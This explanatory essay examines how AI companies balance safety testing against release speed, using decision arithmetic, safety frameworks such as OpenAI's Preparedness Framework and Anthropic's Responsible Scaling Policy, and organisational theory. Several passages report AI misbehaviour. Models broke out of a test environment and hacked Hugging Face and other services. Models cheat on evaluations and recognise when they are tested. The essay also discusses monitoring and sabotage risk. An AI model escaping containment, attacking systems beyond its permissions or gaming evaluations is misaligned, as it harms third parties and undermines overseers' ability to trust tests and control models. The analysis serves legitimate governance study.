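# How organisations govern conflicts between AI objectives such as safety and speed

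## Why safety and speed conflict inside an organisation

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches most people through two kinds of organisation. A *developer* trains the model, a large program that has learned from data to write text, produce computer code or carry out tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Beijing's Moonshot AI are developers. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website or a hospital that reads X-rays with AI. Some companies do both. Public argument about AI safety mostly concerns developers, but Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people meet AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy it without building it.

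Developers and deployers both want safety, speed and revenue. Safety means that the system does not cause serious harm, whether because someone misuses it or because it acts against its operators' intentions. Speed means launching early and launching again soon after. Revenue depends on the system being useful enough that people will pay for it. Developers also want research progress, because today's models help to build their successors. Deployers often make decisions about individual people, so they have more reason to worry about legal compliance and fairness, such as whether a loan model treats comparable applicants alike.

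AI objectives such as safety and speed are often compatible. A *goal conflict* arises when doing better on one objective means doing worse on another, at least for a time. For example, a bank that checks its loan model for unfair treatment launches later than a bank that skips the check. Sometimes a single property of a model serves one goal and harms another. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Customers pay for persistence, but as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI had to balance it against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

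### One release decision

Suppose a developer has finished training a model, and its sales staff have a launch date. The developer's *safety unit*, a team whose main task is to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system may do, has tested the model for two weeks and asks for a third. The model has reached a *release gate*, a point it may not pass until named people approve. Those people must decide whether to allow another week of testing, which may reveal a fault but also gives every rival an extra week to work on its own models.

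A little arithmetic makes the choice clearer. Let *p* be the chance that the next week of tests reveals a serious fault that would otherwise reach users, *H* the harm that finding it now would prevent, and *C* the cost of waiting a week. The extra week is worth its price when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose another week of testing has a 2% chance of catching a fault that would do $500 million of damage. The week is then worth $10 million, so the developer should keep testing if the delay costs $8 million. If a rival announces a competing product and the cost of delay rises to $12 million, the same calculation favours release, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

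Nobody at the gate knows these numbers well. In particular, *p* may not fall steadily, even though testers find the easy faults first and a quiet fortnight suggests there is little left. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025), discovered concerning capabilities only after two months. A team that stopped after a quiet first month would have missed them.

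City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, relaying a *Financial Times* report, says that some of OpenAI's evaluators had only days for testing by April 2025. Published testing periods are more uneven. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists periods disclosed by developers and evaluators, which were collected using an AI model with spot checks. The evaluation group METR had about three weeks with o3, the model whose hurried testing the *Financial Times*'s sources complained of, and received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The British government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop. Under the European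 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most serious risks. The Apollo case suggests that the arithmetic above is a little too smooth, because a developer may learn almost nothing from a test period below a certain length.

### Time, computing power and lost capability

Delay is the most visible drawback of safety work, and testing is only one source of it. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tightening security where it trains and tests its models had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many research jobs had to wait until engineers moved them into better isolated systems.

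Safety also uses computing power. OpenAI now monitors its more capable models during training and testing whenever they use tools such as a code interpreter. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models on the monitored work. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

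The bill for checking research runs matters more when processors are scarce. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model had strained capacity. Where the same hardware can do both jobs, using processors to check research runs leaves fewer to serve paying customers.

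Third, training a model to be safer can make it less capable at other things, a loss that researchers call the *safety tax* or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that reason step by step, defines the tax as the amount by which a model's score on reasoning tests falls after safety training, or zero if the score does not fall.

Researchers disagree about whether the tax is always above zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "inevitably" causes. It cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues with two sets of safety training data, in which better safety came with a larger loss of general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, finds that the results depend on how researchers train and test the models, and recommends measuring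 safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The later position seems sounder, since two data sets cannot establish that a loss is inevitable. The size of the tax also affects which techniques developers use. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it reduces capability only slightly and is easy to add to their existing training process. Researchers can therefore ease the conflict by finding techniques that reduce capability less, even if developers care no more about safety than before.

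In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Before the release, Moonshot deliberately gave up some of the model's capability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

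The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement that Moonshot could otherwise have had. They also put the released model behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7%, whereas the version Moonshot kept back scored higher. Some of the lost skill had legitimate uses, since security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. The gain in safety was fairly modest, because a model that solves four out of five such tasks is still good at hacking. The released model's general coding ability remained high. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Without the uncut version's score on the same test, however, it is unclear whether the cuts reduced ordinary coding ability.

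Time, processors and test scores are hard to add up because they come in different units. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests one way to combine them, by expressing everything as speed. The burden of a safety measure is then the slowdown, across staff and computers together, that would set the developer back as much as the measure does. On that reading, "safety against speed" can describe most of the conflict, including the parts unrelated to launch dates.

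### When the goals support each other, and when they do not

A missed fault can delay an organisation longer than the test that would have caught it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then halted part of its training. A deployer that has to withdraw a faulty service also loses time. Part of *H* therefore falls on the organisation as lost speed, and to that extent caution saves time.

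In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that safety "does not stand in the way of progress", because people and governments will not adopt a technology they distrust. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, made a more careful claim in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He said that the shift of focus to safety will have a cost, and that confidence in American AI companies is worth it. Altman's version is easier to believe, because the cost comes now and any trust would come later.

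Progress on capabilities can also support safety. Redwood Research argues that if each further gain in capability matters less to a developer than the last, a more capable developer will spend more on safety, much as a richer household buys more insurance. But it says the effect is weaker than one might expect, because advances leak to competitors through hiring, products and gossip.

All of this assumes that the organisation bears the damage it causes, which it often does not. Suppose that the developer in the example would bear only 40% of the damage and outsiders the rest. The week of testing is still worth $10 million overall, but only $4 million to the developer, which will release the model rather than lose $8 million by waiting. Open-weight models are an extreme case. Moonshot cannot recall a downloaded copy, and if a criminal uses it to rob a company, the victim bears the loss.

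Delay between the decision and the harm has a similar effect. Waiting sets the company back immediately, while the harm from a release may come years later, when the managers who approved it have changed jobs, or from a model that does not yet exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), conceded that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents, just as badly behaved, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. A company that slows down for that reason accepts a certain loss now to protect against a harm that is only predicted.

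Finally, harm is hard to measure, and the accounts don't record the disasters that testing prevented. Tests are also becoming less informative. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models have begun to cheat on evaluations and to learn when they are being evaluated, so their behaviour under test may not match their behaviour in use. Sales staff can bring a figure for *C* to the meeting, while the safety unit has only a rough guess at *p* and a rougher one at *H*, so a busy executive will probably find the sales staff more persuasive.

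### Competition

Competition mainly affects *C*. A company without rivals loses roughly a week's sales if it waits a week. A company with a rival close behind may lose customers who never return, and perhaps investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

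Safety and speed can conflict even in a company that isn't motivated by greed. Redwood Research describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which takes the risks very seriously but hurries for the sake of safety, because it has a competitor a year behind it and believes that it would be disastrous for the competitor to catch up. Amodei defends a related position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that a leading company can pull others towards better practice, for instance because its rivals copy whatever attracts good recruits. Amodei also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Karpf (2026) is more critical of this reasoning in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that a few companies racing for market share and investors' money are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

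Every developer can use the argument from good intentions against every other. It may still be true in a particular case, but an outsider cannot easily tell when it is.

If all the rivals slowed down together, none would gain time on the others, so much of the extra disadvantage of delay would disappear. Altman has discussed a voluntary pause with competing developers, though Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult to reach. But Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also defend competition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

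### Four ways of handling the conflict

An organisation can make a *trade-off* between the goals, as in the arithmetic above, by accepting a loss on one in return for a large enough gain on another. Enough extra revenue, for example, will justify a little extra risk.

An organisation can instead set a *floor*, a minimum standard on one goal that must be met regardless of gains on another. Lehane's essay, for example, says that if developers can't meet certain safety bars without slowing capability growth, they should put the bars first. Developers usually write their floors into a *safety framework*, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

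An organisation can also pursue the two goals in turn, releasing products for some months and then turning to safety, often after a scare. Managers who work this way never have to compare the goals directly, but a fault that appears while they are focused on products has to wait until they turn to safety.

The last option is to give different units responsibility for different objectives, a *division of goals*. One team works to launch the product and another to find out what is wrong with it, so each goal has a full-time advocate. The two teams will disagree, so the organisation needs *integration*, a way of bringing divided units to one consistent decision, such as a committee, a shared boss or a rule about who prevails. The better the integration, the greater the organisation's *coherence*, the degree to which its units act consistently and leave no risk uncovered. Division can also blur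 *accountability*, which requires a named person or body to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The arrangement may also suffer from what organisation theorists call *decoupling*, in which an organisation keeps a formal structure or policy that has little effect on its actual decisions. For example, a safety unit may write reports that nobody reads before the launch.

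## Holding both goals in one place: trade-offs, minimum standards and reserved resources

A chief executive, a product manager or a small committee often has to pursue both safety and speed, with no separate team to argue for each. Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) helps to explain how safety standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them. Economists have usually assumed that people in this position put a value on every outcome and choose the best total, but the book describes a less orderly process.

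### Acceptable levels, one goal at a time

Cyert and March saw a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. Sales staff want full shelves, for example, while factory managers want long, steady production runs. The coalition settles on an acceptable level for each goal, known as an *aspiration level*, without ever agreeing on how much of one goal is worth how much of another. Managers then take the first plan they find that reaches all of the levels, even if a longer search would turn up a better one.

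When the goals clash, managers tend to attend to them in turn. A firm that wants both steady production and satisfied customers may pursue one this quarter and the other the next. This works as long as the firm has *slack*, meaning more money, staff and time than it strictly needs, which it can use to make up for inconsistent decisions. An AI developer that is short of processors and only a few weeks ahead of a rival has little slack.

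Aspiration levels also move. In Cyert and March's model, the new level is a weighted average of the old level, the firm's own recent performance and the performance of comparable firms:

new level = *a* × old level + *b* × own performance + *c* × others' performance,

where *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Suppose that a developer aims for eight weeks of safety testing, manages six, and sees its rivals take three. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its next target is 6.4 weeks. If it then manages five weeks and its rivals still take three, the target after that is 5.3 weeks. The developer has given up a third of its intended testing time in two releases, though at no point did anyone propose to test less.

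Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve applied these ideas to airlines in *Safe or Profitable?* (2019). They examined how carriers changed their fleets in response to their safety and profit records, and argued that managers prioritise the goal they see as more important for the firm's survival. For an airline, that can easily be safety, since passengers may desert a carrier after a crash. But to executives at an AI developer, falling behind a rival may well look like the bigger threat to the company if outsiders would bear most of the damage from a faulty model.

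### One release date under different rules

Suppose a manager can release a model now, in four weeks or in twelve weeks. The manager gives each option points for value and risk, and scores it as value minus twice the risk.

| Release | Value | Risk | Score | Score after a rival's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 (13 after the launch) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| In four weeks | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| In twelve weeks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

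At first the manager should wait four weeks. Then a rival launches a competing model, which raises the value of releasing now from 10 to 13. That is one point more than the value of waiting, so the manager should release immediately.

Whether the rival's launch changes the decision depends on the weight given to risk. Before the launch, releasing now beats waiting four weeks only if a point of risk counts for less than one point of value. After it, releasing now is better at any weight below 2.5. A manager who chose a weight of 2, thinking it cautious, would wait before the launch but release immediately after it. To keep the original date by weighing alone, the manager would have had to anticipate the launch when choosing the weight.

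If the company also sets a minimum standard of safety by capping risk at 3, immediate release is forbidden whatever its value, and the manager waits four weeks. Decision theorists call such a rule *non-compensatory*, because a gain elsewhere cannot make up for breaking it. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes release gates of this kind for advanced AI, with a switch that can only be 0 or 1 and that stops a release when a critical safety condition fails. The gates are meant to spare engineers the pressure to bypass a check shortly before a launch. The paper mostly describes the design and gives less evidence that a company under pressure would leave the switch alone.

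After the rival's launch, the floor holds the manager to an option worth 4 when another is worth 5, so the company is worse off if the scores are right. The floor also rules out a release with a risk of 3.1, however valuable, but allows one with a risk of 3.0. Even with a floor, the manager still has to weigh four weeks against twelve. The case for a floor is that the scores are often wrong in a predictable direction. People estimate the value of a launch when they badly want to launch, but they can set the floor months earlier, when less is at stake.

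The floor also lasts only until someone changes it. If the manager's superiors raise the limit from 3 to 4 after the rival's launch, immediate release becomes permissible and wins with a score of 5, although nobody has formally broken a rule.

Cyert and March's manager would stop searching once an option was good enough. If the acceptable levels are at least 7 for value and at most 3 for risk, the four-week plan qualifies. Suppose that after the rival's launch, the sales staff come to see any value below 9 as a failure. No option now meets both levels, so the manager must either lower one of them or look for a new option, such as an early release to a few vetted customers. Perhaps the most useful thing about acceptable levels is that failing to meet them can prompt a search for something better than the existing options.

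### Safety frameworks as floors

Nobody can measure a real model's risk on a scale of one to ten, so developers' safety frameworks mostly use capabilities instead. A developer picks a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works out what a model would have to be able to do to contribute to it. That ability becomes a *capability threshold*. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before proceeding. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers. Nine used capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

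OpenAI has two thresholds in each area it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The lower threshold, High, covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The upper threshold, Critical, covers capabilities that could open up new routes to severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models during development as well. An unreleased model still needs protection because thieves could steal it or it could do damage during training.

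Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the upper threshold, Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, not only in training and tests. It also applied its strictest security rules to work with Astra, which delayed some of that work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September further tests had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

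Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. The episode is good evidence that a minimum standard can hold, at least for a while, even when it delays a company. It is weaker evidence that the written framework caused the delay, because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier. Astra was not involved in that attack, but OpenAI cites the attack as one reason for slowing down.

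OpenAI acted because it could not *rule out* the Critical level, and the wording matters. Suppose that the risk of releasing now, in the earlier example, could be anything from 2 to 5. A limit of 3 forbids the release if the product team has to show that the risk is below 3, but permits it if the safety unit has to show that the risk is above 3.

Anthropic has met this difficulty in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. It has applied the stricter safeguards in these doubtful cases.

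Not every company would enforce its own minimum standard every time, because a threshold with expensive consequences gives the company a reason not to find that a model has reached it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, note that Anthropic gave this as one reason for revising its policy. Under the old version, crossing one of the higher thresholds could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. A minimum standard therefore shifts the argument between safety and speed from whether a risk is worth taking to whether the model has reached the threshold.

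They may also argue about which risks need a minimum standard at all. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category in its framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns and investigating misuse. An earlier version of the framework had set a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that runs against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Mowshowitz did not accept that a partly social remedy excused OpenAI from responsibility for this risk. OpenAI's criteria are sensible for deciding what to measure, but they leave slow, diffuse harms to ordinary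 judgement, where a valuable enough launch can outweigh them.

### When a rival ignores the floor

A company that keeps to a minimum safety standard may lose customers to a less careful rival. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

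A rival's launch can raise the value of releasing quickly, as in the example, but that is no reason to relax a safety rule. It can also reduce the extra harm a release would do, because attackers who already have one source of dangerous help gain less from another. If the rival's model gives attackers half the help they would have got from the manager's model, the added risk of releasing now might fall from 4 to 2, which would be within the existing limit of 3.

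This reasoning is fair for one company but dangerous if a whole industry follows it. If five developers each add a risk of 2, each stays under its limit while the total reaches 10. The promise to remain more protective than the rival does not help much, since a company can keep it by being slightly safer than a reckless rival. The protection depends mostly on the judgement that overall risk has not meaningfully increased, and OpenAI makes that judgement about its own conduct.

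Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its if-then rules required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophe unless its measures kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not meet its own standard.

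In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, removing that language and separating what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and keeps this division. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include automated filters and controls on who can bypass them. For models that could replace one of the few world-class experts needed to design a new weapon, it promises protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses. It thinks these models also need much tougher security, enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing them, but it includes that security only in its recommendations to the industry.

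Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the forefront. It also found that one company alone might be unable to meet some of the higher standards. The research organisation RAND has defined a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, and concluded that it is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher standards so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

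Anthropic still makes some firm promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If Anthropic has a model that can dramatically speed up research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all the competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If one competitor finds a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

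These promises don't cover the release-date example, because a rival has just launched, leaving the company without a clear lead, and nothing suggests that the rival is especially careful. In such a case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Its firm commitments therefore stop applying at roughly the point where the pressure to hurry is greatest.

Williams and Freund were particularly worried by the loss of the pause commitment. Breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas Anthropic will face much less trouble if it admits to a high risk in a report and defends the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic's promises generally, with some justification, because the old commitment was never as firm as it looked.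 Since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

But Williams and Freund eventually took a more favourable view. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused, kept it and used the footnote, or dropped it openly, and that dropping it openly was the best option. They also value the Risk Reports that came with the change, which Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. These reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they must explain why the benefits justify the risks.

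Their argument is convincing for the security standards, since a promise that nobody can keep gives no protection. It is less convincing for the pause, because a company can always stop by itself, whatever the consequences, even if perfect security is impossible. The case against pausing rests almost entirely on Anthropic's belief that the world would be less safe if it fell behind, which is the familiar argument from good intentions.

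Organisations can also move a minimum standard less noticeably, by redefining it. Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the policy that on 10 February 2026 it judged Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and involved more subjective assessment than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy contained only a higher threshold.

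Anthropic has revised the higher threshold twice since then. A model now reaches it if it can replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic clarified in the July version that the second test does not count AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes. Each change has a plausible explanation, and Anthropic published an analysis of Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage even though the old rule did not require one. Still, a standard that changes as models approach it gives less protection than a fixed one. Anthropic logs the changes publicly, so outsiders can at least see them.

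OpenAI is also revising its rules, apparently in the opposite direction. In August 2026 it said it would extend its framework to cover training more fully. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was calling for structured safety documents before a developer continues any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company described this as the direction it was heading in and was still working on the rules.

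A minimum standard that applied to every competitor would solve much of the problem. In the example, the same limit might have kept the rival from launching so early, in which case the value of releasing now would have stayed at 10. Anthropic wants outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, and OpenAI has promised to press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Until a shared standard exists, each company has to decide how far it is willing to fall behind competitors to keep its own rule.

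### Reserving computing power and time

An organisation can also promise safety work a minimum level of resources, such as a fixed share of its computers, a number of staff or a number of weeks, whatever else happens. Such a promise is attractive because anyone with access to the records can count processors, whereas risk is hard to measure.

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve resources for safety work. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In May 2024, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received close to that share, and its sources said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors. Jan Leike, one of the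 departing leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

The pledge was loosely worded. "Secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so if OpenAI's capacity later tripled, the pledge would cover less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI also set no schedule, so it could provide very little in the first year and still say that it would catch up. The team also had to request the processors, in competition with people who had products to launch.

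Anthropic's first policy called for using 1% of computing power on *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full abilities so that a test does not underestimate them. In October 2024 it replaced that figure with a more general duty to match the effort an attacker might make. The new wording is closer to what matters, since 1% may be too little or too much, but it is harder to check.

OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 works on a different principle. OpenAI estimates that it uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. The 2023 pledge was a share of the company's total computing power, so the similarity between the figures is a coincidence. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of the computing power it uses to run models, for example, monitoring would use the equivalent of 5% of that total.

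More importantly, researchers who train or test a capable model with tools must also run the monitoring, so the computing power for safety work grows with the research and safety staff do not have to argue for a budget each quarter. The rule also covers staff time. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, the on-call teams should pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

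This arrangement seems sturdier than the pledge, although it serves a different purpose. Monitoring catches bad behaviour in today's models, while the Superalignment team was doing research whose benefits were years away, and a training run can continue even if that research lacks resources. Giving such research priority in a queue may help. When OpenAI moved its research jobs to more secure systems in the summer of 2026, it moved safety and alignment work first.

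Testing time is harder to protect than computing power because every launch date creates pressure to shorten it. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's April 2025 framework appeared shortly after reports that the company had sharply cut its testing times since GPT-4. OpenAI argued in the framework that models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs automated tests that can keep pace, alongside slower expert reviews. A week of automated testing may well cover more than a month of manual testing did, but it may miss the kind of fault that testers discover only after using a model for a while.

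Anthropic's early experience shows that a change in a time limit can be hard to interpret. It had committed to full evaluations at least every three months, and in 2024 it finished a round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months. The change looks like Cyert and March's formula, with the target drifting towards performance. But Anthropic's explanation is also credible. It said the short interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and that the extra three days had improved the results. Testing better but half as often could be safer or more dangerous, depending on how much models change between tests.

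Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would cost it relatively little. So far, Anthropic has preferred to publish the goals with target dates and report its progress, without binding itself to meet them. One goal was to build an internal method for breaking through its own filters on chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target. Anthropic can meet a goal like this only by producing results, whereas it could spend a budget on a great deal of useless activity. The weakness is that Anthropic both sets the goal and judges whether it has met it. It would probably be better to combine the two approaches, with a guaranteed budget for research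 that may fail and public goals for work with a clear finish.

### The conflict as a lasting paradox

Some management scholars think this balancing is a mistake. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, argue that creating value with AI and using it responsibly form a *paradox*, meaning that the two persistently contradict and depend on each other. A reckless company eventually loses value through fines and failures, while an overcautious one falls behind its competitors. New technology, rules and rivals will bring the conflict back whatever a company decides today.

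Up to this point they are surely right. The rival's launch in the release-date example reopened a question that the manager had settled. But Jafari and colleagues go on to claim that treating the conflict as a trade-off makes it steadily worse. They picture a manager who chooses whatever maximises

λ*V* − (1 − λ)*R*,

where *V* is value, *R* is risk and λ is the weight on value. (With λ at one third, this ranks options exactly as the scores in the example do.) Conditions keep changing and the company always responds late, so it is forever carrying out a plan designed for the past. They conclude that the tension between the goals must keep growing, and that companies which accept the paradox will do better in the long run if their surroundings are volatile enough.

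The mathematics does not support this. Their formula for the growth of tension depends on how fast conditions change and how late the company responds, but not on λ or anything else about how the company reached its decision. A company that accepted the paradox but responded equally late would see the same growth. Their definition has a similar problem. One of its requirements is that no single choice gives both the highest value and the lowest risk. The release-date example meets that requirement, because releasing now has the highest value and waiting twelve weeks has the lowest risk, yet it is an ordinary trade-off.

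The practical evidence is also thin. Jafari and colleagues reviewed 88 studies and asked twelve specialists to rate their framework on seven-point scales. Practical usefulness averaged 5.4, the lowest of the five averages. The specialists liked the framework, but their ratings don't show whether it helps companies make better decisions.

Jafari and colleagues offer four strategies for managers who believe in the paradox. One is to alternate between the goals, a practice Cyert and March had already observed. Jafari and colleagues add the useful condition that the organisation must be able to commit credibly to the cycle. For example, if a developer spends the spring on products and promises to spend the summer on safety, its staff must believe it will keep that promise.

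Another strategy is to accept the tension as permanent and productive. The manager would still face the same choice between now, four weeks and twelve weeks, but would expect people to challenge the four-week date and could decide in advance who may reopen it and on what evidence. This is good advice, though someone who believes firmly in trade-offs could follow it too.

The most valuable strategy is to look for a new arrangement that serves both goals, which Jafari and colleagues recommend for organisations with the skill and money to innovate. For example, the manager could spend the four weeks automating part of the tests, so that the next model needs only one week of testing. That would make the next decision easier, whatever weight anyone gives to risk. An ordinary calculation can include this option only if somebody thinks of it, and a manager busy scoring three dates may not. The danger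 of treating the conflict as a paradox is that this approach never rules out a release. Without a minimum standard, a manager can sincerely and thoughtfully manage the tension and still approve one risky release after another.

Jafari and colleagues also suggest handling the conflict differently for different AI applications, provided that the applications are separate enough. A bank could put its loan model through a slow, careful process and approve a tool for summarising meetings in an afternoon. A developer with a single flagship model has less room to do this, because its cautious and impatient customers are waiting for the same release.

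## When it pays to give different goals to different units

A developer with a single flagship model can still make one team responsible for safety and another for speed. Economists and organisation theorists have studied such divisions for decades, usually with teachers, salespeople or factory managers in mind. Most of their reasons for dividing goals weaken when the teams' work is closely connected, as it often is in AI.

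### When only one goal is easy to measure

Suppose an engineer is responsible for both the speed and the safety of a new model. The company can measure speed fairly well by checking which deadlines the engineer met. It measures safety badly, since a year without accidents may reflect careful work or luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should pay someone in this position. A simple version of the engineer's pay is

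pay = *a* + *b*₁(*t*₁ + *e*₁) + *b*₂(*t*₂ + *e*₂),

where *a* is a fixed salary, *t*₁ is effort on speed and *t*₂ is effort on safety. The company cannot see effort directly. It sees only a measure of each, which includes an error, *e*₁ or *e*₂, that averages zero. The bonus rates are *b*₁ for speed and *b*₂ for safety.

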